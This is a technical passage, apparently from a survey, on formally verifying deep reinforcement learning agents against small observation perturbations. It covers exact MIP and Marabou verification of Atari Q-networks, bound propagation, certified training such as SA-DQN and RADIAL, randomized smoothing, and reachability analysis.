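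The comparison with the DQN changes both the network and the verifier. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and searches differently from a MIP solver. The MIP encoding that Lazarus and Kochenderfer had published for binarized networks also covers ReLUs, so they could have used it to verify the DQN too. Because they didn't, the gap between 0 and 26 could come from the precision of the weights, the solver, or both.

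The two binarized networks can be compared more directly because they share a verifier, and the larger one has 13 fewer certificates. But "not certified" covers both timeouts and counterexamples. If the larger network's 24 failures were all timeouts, all its choices might be stable, and the remedy would be a faster solver. If they were all counterexamples, the agent would change its action on almost half the frames after a disturbance too small to see, and it would need different training. The paper attributes the DQN's failures to the time limit, so they were presumably all timeouts.

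The number of certificates is also hard to interpret without the game score. A certificate requires only that a network's chosen action stay the same, so a network that always moves left would get all 50 certificates. The binarized network with the DQN's design may respond to few details of the screen, which would make it both stable and bad at the game.

Finally, the experiment covers only one game. If the 50 frames were a random sample, a result of 0 out of 50 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Frames from the same game tend to look alike, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 independent cases would.

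### How small the perturbation set is

The ℓ1 radius of 0.01 limits the total change to the observation's 28,224 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the original frames have 256 grey levels, the total change is at most 0.01 × 255 = 2.55 grey levels. One pixel in one of the four frames can become two levels brighter, or two pixels can each change by one level.

The perturbation set itself is infinite, since the solver allows fractions of a grey level. But it contains only a limited number of images with whole grey levels. With n numbers in the observation, there is one unchanged image, and there are 2n images in which a single number changes by one level. Another 2n have a single number that changes by two levels, and 2n(n − 1) have two numbers that change by one level each. The total is

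2n² + 2n + 1,

which is about 1.6 billion for n = 28,224. The true figure is somewhat lower because a black pixel can't become darker.

Testing could almost prove stability here, which it normally cannot do. Running the DQN once takes about 9.3 million multiplications, so running it on all 1.6 billion images takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. A graphics processor that sustains 10 trillion multiplications per second would finish in about 25 minutes, which is less than the time limit for one proof. The result would hold only for images with whole-number grey levels, but the agent would see no others if its frames are stored that way.

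The set also excludes very mild disturbances. No viewer would notice if every pixel were brightened by one grey level, but the total change would be 28,224/255, or about 110.7, which is some 11,000 times the radius. A certificate from this experiment therefore does not cover a slightly brighter screen.

### Why the search may have been easy

Judging from the network's design, few hidden units can change state with such a small set, but Lazarus and Kochenderfer did not measure this.

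In the binarized network with the DQN's design, each first-layer unit adds or subtracts 256 pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Without the scaling factor, a total change of 0.01 in the pixels moves the sum by at most 0.01. If half the weights are negative, the sum can range from −128 to 128. If the sums were spread evenly over that range, about one of the 12,800 first-layer units would be close enough to its threshold to flip.

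If all the hidden units are sign functions and no first-layer unit flips, the later layers receive the same inputs as they do for the clean image, so the Q-values and the action cannot change. A verifier can prove this without any search by comparing 12,800 sums with their thresholds. Even if a few units flip, each changes a second-layer sum of 512 terms by only 2, so most second-layer units will not flip. Many of the 39 certificates may therefore have required very little computation.

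The 11 failures are then harder to explain. One possible cause is that much of the Q\*bert screen is black. On an all-black patch, every filter's sum is exactly zero. If the threshold is also zero, brightening a pixel with a negative weight flips the unit, however small the radius. Some of the failures could also be false counterexamples, because the sign encoding is ambiguous at zero. Batch normalization would usually remove both problems. Counting the units exactly at their threshold on the clean frames would show whether this happened.

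The DQN should be no more fragile at this radius. Its ReLUs don't jump the way sign units do, and a ReLU with a pre-activation near zero outputs almost nothing whether it is on or off. If none of them changes state within the set, every margin is a linear function of the pixels, and its smallest value is

m − 0.01 · g,

where m is the margin on the clean image and g is the size of the steepest slope of the margin with respect to any single pixel. With a margin of 0.05, the action is unstable only if that slope is at least 5. Training counted every reward as 1 or −1, so with a slope of 5, turning one pixel from black to white would be worth as much as five rewards. That seems unlikely for most pixels, though adversarial attacks on other networks are a reason not to rule it out.

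Small margins are a more realistic source of instability. If two of the six actions have the same effect at some point in the game, their Q-values may differ by only 0.001, and a slope of 0.1 is enough to reverse their order. This could make some of the 50 choices unstable, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

### Why Marabou may have certified nothing

If few of the DQN's units can change state, the search should be short, and the zero needs another explanation. A plausible one is how the solver handles a large network. Marabou had to load 21,632 ReLUs and about 9.3 million coefficients, then compute bounds for every unit, before it could begin to branch.

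Later changes to Marabou support this explanation. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a preprocessing step that repeatedly passes limits through all the constraints. This step could take up much of the first version's running time, and a better data structure made it about 60 times as fast. The first version also saved its whole table of equations each time it split a case, while the new one saves only the limits.

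Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 problems, with one hour of processor time for each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The problems came from a robot controller, the ACAS Xu networks, and classifiers of digits and traffic signs. The gain on a DQN could be larger or smaller, and the early version may not be the one that verified the Q\*bert agent.

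*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives some direct evidence of how well Marabou handled convolutional networks at the time. The experiments covered 900 robustness problems on three digit classifiers with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. Each problem involved only one rival label and had a one-hour time limit. Marabou was run both on its own and with an extension that first removes part of the network and restores it only as needed. In total, 575 problems were settled by at least one of the two versions, and Marabou on its own settled at most 514.

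The DQN has nearly five times as many hidden units as the largest of those classifiers, 36 times as many inputs, and five rival actions instead of one, and Marabou had half as much time for it. The classifiers' perturbations were much larger, though. Their smallest radius was also 0.01, but under the ℓ∞ norm, so the 784 pixels could change by up to 7.84 in total. The classifier results therefore show that Marabou struggled with networks of a few thousand neurons, but they don't establish whether network size or the perturbations caused this.

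Marabou may also have lost the advantage of the ℓ1 norm by computing limits from each pixel's range separately. Those limits would have allowed a total change of 282 instead of 0.01, so Marabou would have treated many more units as unstable than the true set requires. The loose limits would have made the search hard even though the question was easy.

### A rerun that would separate the explanations

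A useful rerun would test all three networks with the same verifiers, which is now possible using Marabou 2.0 alone. It accepts sign units as well as ReLUs, and it has a mode that computes bounds as usual and then passes the problem to Gurobi as a MIP. Running each network with and without this mode would show how much of the difference comes from the search and how much from the network.

The verifier should start from first-layer bounds that account for the ℓ1 norm. For every frame, the researchers would need to record the number of unstable neurons, the time before the first branch, the number of branches, and whether the run ended in a proof, a confirmed counterexample or a timeout.

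If the solver's handling of size explains the DQN's result of zero, the DQN should have few unstable neurons, and a current verifier should settle most of the 50 frames with little or no branching. If the search itself is hard, hundreds or thousands of neurons will remain unstable even with the better limits, and the runs will time out after many branches. In that case, binarization would be a more likely reason for the 26 certificates.

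The comparison should also include a tool that runs on GPUs, such as α,β-CROWN. Wu and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 721 problems in the 2023 verification competition, while Marabou, which ran only on CPUs, solved 594. The gap was widest on large networks.

Repeating the test at increasing radii would be more informative than a single count. At 0.01, all three networks might be stable on nearly every frame, and we would learn little about binarization. With several radii, we could compare the networks' robustness by the radius at which each starts to lose certificates, and their ease of verification by the radius at which timeouts begin. Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained all of these designs on six other games, so the test could be extended to those games too.

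The researchers would also have to check whether the smaller network was easier to verify because it played poorly. They could save the larger binarized network at several points during training, including one where it scores about 500. If that version yields as many certificates as the smaller network did, weak play may explain the smaller network's 39 certificates better than size does.

### Other exact verification of Atari agents

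In an earlier attempt, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) used a DQN that plays Pong perfectly to train a decision tree, a chain of simple yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Instead of pixels, the tree takes seven numbers extracted from the screen, including the positions and velocities of the ball and the paddle. The study measured the tree's robustness at five points and used Reluplex to do the same for a neural network with the same inputs.

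With seven inputs, the problem is more like the low-dimensional controllers described earlier than like a DQN. The result also doesn't cover the step that turns the screen into those seven numbers. If a disturbed image makes that step misplace the ball by more than the certified distance, the certificate no longer applies.

The 65 certificates for the two binarized Q\*bert networks appear to be the only ones that exact verification has produced for Atari agents that act directly on pixels. Bound propagation has also produced certificates for Atari agents, but without an exact search. The policies in the benchmarks of Marzari and colleagues, whose survey appeared four years after the Q\*bert experiment, are all fully connected networks with few inputs. Several of the tools they list, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, accept convolutional networks, so the software is not the obstacle.

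## Bound-based certificates for image-based Q-networks

A verifier can certify the chosen action without searching through the on and off states of the hidden units if guaranteed bounds on the Q-values show that no other action's Q-value can reach that of the chosen action. The fastest bounds to compute take little more work than running the network, so this approach can handle a full-size DQN. If the bounds are too loose, however, they can't determine whether the action is stable.

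### Limits on Q-values and limits on margins

In the three-action network at radius 0.2, interval arithmetic shows that Q₁ is at least 1.3, Q₂ is at most 1.4 and Q₃ is at most 1.2. These bounds rule out action 3 but not action 2, so they cannot certify action 1, even though it is stable. The lower limit on Q₁ comes from s = 0.8 and the upper limit on Q₂ comes from s = 1.2, so no single input produces both.

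The verifier can bound the margin directly instead:

Q₁ − Q₂ = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5.

Writing the margin as one expression helps when two actions use the same hidden units, as they do in a DQN, because much of the uncertainty then cancels. But it is not always enough. If the verifier still treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, it combines h₁ = 0.8 with h₂ = 0.2 and gets −0.1, as before.

In the example, the verifier also has to use the fact that both units depend on s. Within the set, h₁ equals s, and the LP relaxation limits h₂ to at most (s − 0.8)/2. Substituting both gives

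Q₁ − Q₂ ≥ s − (s − 0.8) − 0.5 = 0.3.

The margin is positive for every s in the set, so action 2 is never chosen, and 0.3 is also the true minimum. The Q-values have to be subtracted before bounding, because using the same relaxation to bound each one separately would give 1.3 and 1.4 again. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, therefore treats verification as one minimization per rival action and certifies the choice if every minimum is positive.

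### Linear bounds, step by step

Linear bound propagation extends this substitution to networks with many layers. The verifier begins with a lower limit l and an upper limit u on every pre-activation x, often from interval arithmetic. Units that are always on or always off within these limits are already linear. For an unstable unit, the verifier uses two straight lines:

αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

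The upper line is the top edge of the triangle in the LP relaxation. The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The verifier then writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each unstable unit's output with the unit's lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative, so the replacements never raise the margin. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes that sum and repeats the process until only pixels remain. The result is a linear function of the image that never exceeds the true margin within the perturbation set.

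Minimizing that function doesn't require a solver. If it is a·x + b, with one coefficient in a for each input, its smallest value within radius ε of the clean image x₀ is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values for an ℓ∞ set and the largest absolute value for an ℓ1 set. For example, the margin over action 3 in the toy network is 2s − 1.5. At s = 1 it equals 0.5, and its coefficient is 2, so the minimum at radius 0.2 is 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1.

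This last step takes full account of the norm, unlike hidden-unit limits computed from each pixel's separate range.

The choice of α also affects the bound. Fast-Lin, the method that Everett and colleagues build on, makes the two lines parallel by setting α to u/(u − l). For h₂ at radius 0.2, this makes α 0.5, and the lower line falls to −0.1 at s = 0.8, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The resulting lower limit on Q₂ is 0.8, which is looser than the correct 1.0 that both interval arithmetic and α = 0 give. α-CROWN improves such bounds by gradient ascent on the slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the ascent can stop at any time.

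The full LP relaxation can give a tighter bound because it keeps both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for each unit, while the linear method uses only one line as the lower bound. Both relaxations loosen as the perturbation set grows. Everett explains that splitting the set into smaller pieces can help, and this works well for controllers with few inputs. For a stack of 28,224 pixel values, halving the range of one value has almost no effect, and halving all of them creates 2^28,224 pieces.

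### Acting on the highest lower bound

An agent has to act even when no action is stable. Lütjens, Everett and How addressed this problem in 2019 with CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), which Everett and colleagues later extended. A CARRL agent assumes that the true observation lies somewhere in the perturbation set around the observation it receives. For each action, it computes a lower bound on the Q-value over this set, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

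This rule can choose a different action from an ordinary DQN. Suppose the three-action network observes s = 0.7 and the radius is 0.4. The ordinary agent takes action 3, which scores 1.3. Over the whole set, from 0.3 to 1.1, the lowest possible scores are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 for actions 1, 2 and 3. An agent with exact lower bounds would take action 2, even though some other action scores higher at each input in the set. A looser bound can change that choice. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the bound for action 2 is only 0.825, so CARRL would take action 3.

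CARRL also gives a limit on how much worse its action can be than the best action for the true observation. This limit is the highest upper bound on any Q-value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's Q-value. In the example at s = 1 and radius 0.2, the limit is 1.7 − 1.3 = 0.4, although action 1 is best throughout the set and the real loss is zero. The guarantee assumes that training has found the optimal Q-values, which is rarely the case.

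Everett and colleagues tested CARRL with linear bounds on two small problems. In CartPole, an adversary that changed each input by up to 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's reward from the maximum of 200 to 105. CARRL with a radius of 0.1 restored it to 200. In the other problem, an agent with 11 possible headings had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent, whose position it observed imperfectly. CARRL reduced collisions, but the reward fell sharply above a radius of about 0.2. At a radius of 2, the agent ran away from the other one and never reached its goal.

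Computing the bounds added little time per decision on an ordinary processor, raising it from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds in CartPole and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in collision avoidance. In collision avoidance, the bounds and the full LP relaxation led to the same action more than 99% of the time at radii below 0.1. These networks had at most two layers of 64 units, so the agreement may not extend to a DQN.

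In its Atari experiment, CARRL computes the exact worst case by enumeration instead of using linear bounds. An adversary moved the ball in Pong down by up to seven pixels. The agent knew the form of the attack and ran its DQN once for each position the ball might really have, which was feasible because there were so few. The reward peaked when the agent's assumed shift was close to the adversary's actual one. A misplaced ball is a more realistic disturbance than small changes to every pixel, but this method requires knowing the form of the disturbance in advance.

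### Training a network that is easier to certify

CARRL does not change the network's weights. The largest shares of certified actions on Atari come from networks trained to have tight bounds.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added a penalty to DQN training and called the result a state-adversarial DQN, or SA-DQN. For each observation, the penalty is the largest amount by which any other action's Q-value can exceed that of the originally preferred action within the perturbation set. The penalty stops decreasing once every other action's Q-value is lower by at least a small constant throughout that set.

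Computing the largest lead exactly during training would be too slow, so the paper compares two approximations. PGD searches for the input that gives the largest lead, but it can miss that input and underestimate the lead. A convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the lead, so lowering that bound in training also limits the true lead. The paper tests both on four games with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, which lets every pixel change by up to one grey level.

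The versions trained with the relaxation had certificates for 100% of their actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The versions trained with PGD had none in any game. Yet in Pong, the PGD version kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, so its lack of certificates reflects the looseness of the bounds more than the agent's behavior.

The ordinary DQN also had no certificates, but attacks cut its Pong score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, so many of its choices really were unstable at this radius. An agent trained with attacks on half of its frames also fell to −21 under attack, and it scored only 10.1 in undisturbed games.

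Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, used cheaper interval bounds in a method called RADIAL. For each rival, the penalty multiplies two numbers. One is the chosen action's margin m on the clean image. The other is the overlap between the two actions' ranges plus a safety allowance:

m × max(0, rival's upper limit − chosen action's lower limit + m/2).

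In the three-action example at radius 0.2, both rivals have a clean margin of 0.5. The overlap term is 1.4 − 1.3 + 0.25 = 0.35 for action 2 and 1.2 − 1.3 + 0.25 = 0.15 for action 3. Multiplying each overlap by its margin gives a total penalty of 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.25. Training would adjust the weights to reduce this penalty even though action 1 is already stable, because the goal is a network whose stability can be proved with interval bounds.

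Multiplying by the margin also keeps the penalty close to zero for swaps between actions of nearly equal value. Everett and colleagues note that four of the six actions in Pong have no effect, so many swaps are harmless. This may explain why the RADIAL agent never loses a point under attack, even though only 89.4% of its Pong actions have certificates.

The table gives mean scores from Oikarinen and colleagues, who trained all the robust agents for a radius of 1/255 and attacked every frame with PGD. The certified share is the proportion of actions during play for which the bounds proved stability at that radius.

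| Game | Agent | Clean | Attack, 1/255 | Attack, 3/255 | Attack, 5/255 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 97.6% |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 98.1% |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 100% |
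| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% |
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.4% |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% |

Robust training lowered scores only slightly. The largest loss was SA-DQN's 12% in Freeway, and the RADIAL agents scored within about 2% of the standard DQN or better. An earlier robust method, by Fischer and colleagues, reduced scores much more, with its agent scoring only 239 in BankHeist. But Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose these four games because they are easy for Q-learning. The losses could be larger in games that require finer distinctions between images.

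Each certificate covers only perturbations up to the radius it was computed for. SA-DQN has certificates for all its Pong actions at 1/255 but loses almost every point under attack at 5/255. The scores at larger radii come only from attacks, so RADIAL's perfect Pong score at 5/255 doesn't guarantee that it would withstand a stronger attack at that radius.

Measured rates also vary between studies of the same method. Zhang and colleagues reported 47.5% for SA-DQN in RoadRunner, and Oikarinen and colleagues found 60.2%. Differences in the trained agent, the episodes or the bounds could each explain the gap.

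Another way to make certification easy is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) trains such a network, called SortRL, to imitate a DQN. If no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, a disturbance of size ε can lower the chosen action's score by at most ε and raise another action's by at most ε. A margin above 2ε therefore certifies the action without following bounds through the layers. In RoadRunner, the paper reports a score of 32,433 for SortRL under attack at 20/255, where RADIAL scored 0. These are again scores under attack, and SortRL is a new network, not a certified version of the original DQN.

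### Smoothing with random noise

Randomized smoothing requires no information about the network's layers. The agent adds Gaussian noise to its observations, and the guarantee applies to the network's average output over that noise. A disturbance that is small compared with the noise barely changes the distribution of noisy images, so it can't change the average much, even if the network's output varies sharply between similar images.

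CROP, a method from 2022, applies this idea to single actions. As *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explains, it computes a certified radius from the gap between the two highest Q-values. Suppose all Q-values lie between 0 and 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the noise-averaged values of the best action and its closest rival. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best action stays ahead for any disturbance with an ℓ2 size below

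(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.013. Changing every pixel of a single 84 by 84 frame by one grey level has an ℓ2 size of 84/255, or 0.33, which is about 26 times as large.

The certificate covers the action with the highest average Q-value, which can differ from the action that the original DQN takes on the clean image. The agent can't compute the average exactly, so it estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the observation. Because the estimate could be wrong by chance, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

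*CAMP in the Odyssey* certifies the expected total reward of a noisy agent. The agent plays many episodes, adding fresh noise at every step, and records the reward from each. Suppose it earns at least 20 points in 95% of 10,000 episodes. To allow for chance, the method subtracts √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of episodes and 1 − α is the confidence. At 95% confidence this is 1.4 percentage points, so the true probability is at least 93.6%. An adversary with a total budget of τ can lower that probability p to no less than

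Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ).

If τ = σ, the agent still earns 20 points with probability at least 70%. The guaranteed probability falls to 32% at τ = 2σ and 7% at τ = 3σ. Repeating the calculation for every reward level and combining the results gives a lower bound on the expected reward.

The budget τ limits the combined ℓ2 size of all disturbances in an episode. Shifting every pixel of one frame by one grey level in each of 1,000 steps would require a budget of about 10.4. If σ were equal to this τ, the noise would have a standard deviation of 10.4 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognizable. The guarantee is therefore more useful for weak or infrequent disturbances.

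Noise also lowers the agent's reward even without an attack. CAMP tries to limit this drop by changing the training. Its loss function favors larger certified radii at individual steps, which could interfere with learning accurate Q-values. A separate reference network therefore learns the Q-values in the usual way, and the agent's own network learns to imitate its choices. CAMP achieved up to twice the certified expected reward of earlier training methods.

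*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends these guarantees to an exponential utility of reward, which can give bad episodes more weight than good ones. Training the agent to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, especially for strong disturbances, but too much caution lowered it.

PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method described by Marzari and colleagues, combines linear bounds with probabilities in a different way. It puts an upper bound on the probability that an input from the perturbation set causes an unsafe action, without assuming a specific noise model. It can analyze an ordinary trained network, but a counterexample may still exist even when the probability is very low.

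### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

RADIAL's 99.4% in RoadRunner isn't directly comparable with the 26 certificates out of 50 that exact verification produced for the larger binarized Q\*bert agent, partly because the allowed disturbances differ. RADIAL's ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 allows a total change of 27.7 across the 7,056 pixels of a single frame, while the Q\*bert experiment allowed 0.01 across four frames.

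Even so, the RADIAL certificates don't cover everything in the Q\*bert set. If both experiments use a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 radius of 0.01 lets one pixel change by two grey levels, while an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 lets each pixel change by only one level. An ℓ∞ certificate at 3/255 would cover both sets.

The networks differ just as much. Zhang et al. and Oikarinen et al. trained theirs to have tight bounds, then certified them with bounds of this kind. Lazarus and Kochenderfer binarized their networks but did not train them for stability. Neither approach certified anything on an ordinary DQN at the radius it used.

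The frames and games also differ. The certified shares for SA-DQN and RADIAL cover every action during play, so a long stretch of similar, easy frames can raise them. The Q\*bert test used 50 selected frames. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which attacked several of these robust agents, reports that SA-DQN and RADIAL used simpler versions of the usual Atari settings.

A bound-based method can fail to certify an action because the action is unstable or because the bounds are too loose, while a complete verifier fails because it finds a counterexample or times out. CAMP certifies an expected reward, so it gives no comparable percentage of unchanged actions. CROP certifies single actions and can therefore yield a share of certified actions, but that share describes the noise-averaged policy.

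A fair comparison would apply both approaches to the same network, frames and perturbation set. A rerun of the Q\*bert test could include linear bounds, which might certify many of the DQN's 50 choices without any search.

### Bounds inside an exact search

A complete verifier can combine bounds with search. MIP verifiers use bounds to fix stable units, set big-M constants and rule out rival actions before they branch. α,β-CROWN also uses linear bounds instead of a linear program at each node of its search tree. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing these bounds in parallel on GPUs lets the tool handle problems that are hard for traditional methods.

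The β in the name refers to a way of using the information from each split. Suppose the search fixes an unstable unit as on. On that branch, the unit's pre-activation x is at least zero, so for any β ≥ 0,

margin ≥ margin − βx.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the *whole* perturbation set is therefore a valid lower bound on the margin in this branch. The verifier searches for the β that gives the highest bound. It can handle the split with the same fast propagation as before, without setting up a new linear program.

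Ladner and colleagues list further additions to the tool, including two methods that tighten the bounds with cutting planes. Cutting planes are extra inequalities, like the two-variable ones that Kim and Luedtke use for binarized networks. Marzari and colleagues caution that some tools are complete only if they use exhaustive branching or a linear programming solver.

Robustly trained agents would be good candidates for such a search. In RoadRunner, bounds left between 40% and 52% of SA-DQN's actions undecided, depending on the study. A complete verifier could determine which of those actions are stable. Certified training left the classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues with relatively few unstable neurons. If it does the same for a DQN, many of these searches could be short.

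## What a certificate for one frame leaves uncovered

A certificate guarantees that an agent's action on one observation stays the same under every disturbance in the perturbation set. A user who concludes from this that the agent is robust in play is making further assumptions, any of which can be false.

### Stable actions and good actions

Suppose a Q-network controls a car that follows another car, with two actions, accelerate and brake. On one observation the network scores accelerate at 5 and brake at 2, and the margin between them stays above 2.5 throughout the perturbation set, so accelerate is certified as stable. But if the car ahead is very close, the true long-run rewards might be −10 for accelerating and 4 for braking. In that case the certificate is still correct, but the agent chooses the action with 14 less long-run reward under every allowed disturbance.

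On another observation, the scores are accurate and nearly equal, 2.000 for accelerate and 1.999 for brake. A tiny disturbance can reverse their order, so the choice is unstable, but the switch costs only 0.001. If the Q-values are the true values under best play and γ is 0.99, an agent that made such a switch at every step would lose at most

0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1.

The loss from a switch in action depends on the Q-values for the clean image, because the disturbance changes what the agent sees, not the road. If the clean image gives accelerate a Q-value of 2 and brake a Q-value of −1, a disturbance that makes the agent brake lowers the Q-value of its action by 3, however close the two Q-values are on the disturbed image.

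A verifier can ignore harmless switches by using the set of allowed actions described earlier. For example, it could allow every action whose clean Q-value is within 0.01 of the highest. This still relies on the network's own estimates, so it doesn't help with the first case.

A proof of safety, like a certificate of stability, doesn't show that an agent does its task. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, point out that a car that always decelerates never hits the car ahead. Its action is also stable for every possible observation, but it fails at its task of staying close to the car ahead.

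### From one frame to a whole episode

Certificates for single decisions can together give a guarantee for a whole episode. Suppose the game is deterministic, disturbances affect only the agent's observations, and every decision in an undisturbed episode has a certificate. The first action is then the same with or without a disturbance, so the game moves to the same state and produces the same clean frame. The next decision also has a certificate, so the same reasoning applies to it and to every later decision. The disturbed agent therefore plays the same episode and gets the same score.

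This chain of certificates breaks if even one frame lacks one. If the agent changes its action at that frame, the game may move to frames that nobody has checked. In RoadRunner, 99.4% of the RADIAL agent's decisions are certified, which leaves about six in every 1,000 uncertified. The smoothing guarantees on total reward avoid this problem because they cover whole episodes.

Marzari and colleagues warn that errors can compound even if a policy is locally robust at every step. The chain rules this out in the deterministic case, because no action changes. Errors can still build up if the game has random events, if the episode starts from an unchecked position, or if the actions are continuous and each one shifts slightly.

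For a deterministic game, a verifier could try to continue past a gap. It would list the actions that an allowed disturbance might cause, run the game's emulator once for each, and check the frames that follow. With six gaps along each path and two possible actions at each gap, it would be feasible to check all 2⁶ = 64 paths. With gaps at half of 1,000 decisions, as for SA-DQN in RoadRunner, there could be about 2⁵⁰⁰ paths. None of the Atari studies described above reports trying this.

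### One altered frame in four inputs

Each input is a stack of four frames, so consecutive inputs overlap. The agent bases one decision on frames 1 to 4, the next on frames 2 to 5, and so on. If the camera records frame 4 with an error, the same error appears in four consecutive inputs, moving from the newest position in the first to the oldest in the fourth.

A verifier that treats each decision separately allows a different disturbance to frame 4 each time, even though both decisions use the same recorded frame. Let d be the change to one pixel of frame 4, between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the chosen action's smallest margin is 0.05 + d at the first decision and 0.05 − d at the second. Each decision is unstable on its own, the first with d = −0.1 and the second with d = 0.1. But changing both actions would require d to be at most −0.05 and at least 0.05, which is impossible.

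Separate checks are still sound because they cover every consistent disturbance, along with many inconsistent ones. A counterexample for a single decision also remains valid, since the four frames in one stack can have four different errors. The problem arises only for sequences of decisions. If ten successive decisions are each unstable, a single real disturbance might change only one or two of them.

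A joint program can rule out the inconsistent sequences by giving each frame one set of variables and using it in every stack that contains the frame. Ten decisions involve 13 frames, which need 91,728 pixel variables instead of the 282,240 needed for ten separate stacks. However, the program needs ten copies of the DQN, with 216,320 ReLUs in total. And if the first action changes, the later frames change too, so the program has to include a model of the game.

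Marzari and colleagues describe a related problem for recurrent policies, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next instead of a stack of frames. A verifier should consider only hidden states that a real history could produce. Standard methods can't distinguish these from impossible ones, so they may report false counterexamples. Frame stacking is easier to handle because a linear equation can require two copies of a frame to be equal.

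### Verifying the agent together with its environment

Multi-step verification follows a changed action into the states it leads to. The method of Bacci and colleagues needs an update function, which gives the next state for each state and action, and an observation function, which gives what the agent sees. In their cruise control task, the state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. The agent sees its own speed and the distance between the cars, and either accelerates or decelerates at 1 m/s². The car ahead drives at a constant 28 m/s, and the agent is unsafe if the distance reaches zero.

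The method starts with a set of possible states and computes a larger set that contains every state reachable in one step. For each action, a MIP describes a state in the current set, the resulting observation, the network, the condition that this action scores highest, and the next state. Because the action is fixed, the program needs no selectors. The solver then finds the next state's limit in a given direction, such as the smallest possible distance between the cars. Solving one program per direction gives a polyhedron around the reachable states.

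If observation noise can lead to either action, both programs have solutions and the method follows both actions. The proof therefore doesn't require action stability, only that no resulting path is unsafe.

The computation stops when every state in the newest set is already in an earlier one. No new states can appear after that, so if none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the agent stays safe indefinitely.

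The choice of directions can decide whether this works. Rectangles bound each variable separately and don't capture how the two cars' positions are related, so in the cruise control task they allowed a collision that could not happen. Octagons captured that relationship, but they also tracked each car's position, which grows without bound, so the sets never repeated. Bacci and colleagues succeeded with directions that tracked the distance between the cars but not their positions on the road.

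Their networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 ReLUs each, and every agent had a 300-second limit. The times are averages over the successful proofs, and those for the ball use rectangles.

| Task | State variables | Proved safe | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 11 of 11 | 40 |
| Cruise control, exact observations | 6 | 20 of 22 | 171 |
| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | 6 | 5 of 22 | 124 |
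| CartPole, time step 0.001 | 4 | 4 of 6 | 67 |
| CartPole, time step 0.02 | 4 | 3 of 6 | 174 |

Bacci and colleagues interpret the fall from 20 to 5 as a loss of safety under noise. But the computed sets are larger than the true ones, so the result is inconclusive when they include an unsafe state. Some of the other 17 agents may be safe.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to policies that choose actions at random. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

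p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …),

where z_j is the score of action j. A MIP can't express the exponential directly, so the solver instead finds the highest and lowest score of each action over a set of states, which takes two programs per action. An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. (The paper's formula uses 1 minus each rival's lowest score, which is probably a misprint, since it can make the upper limit too low.)

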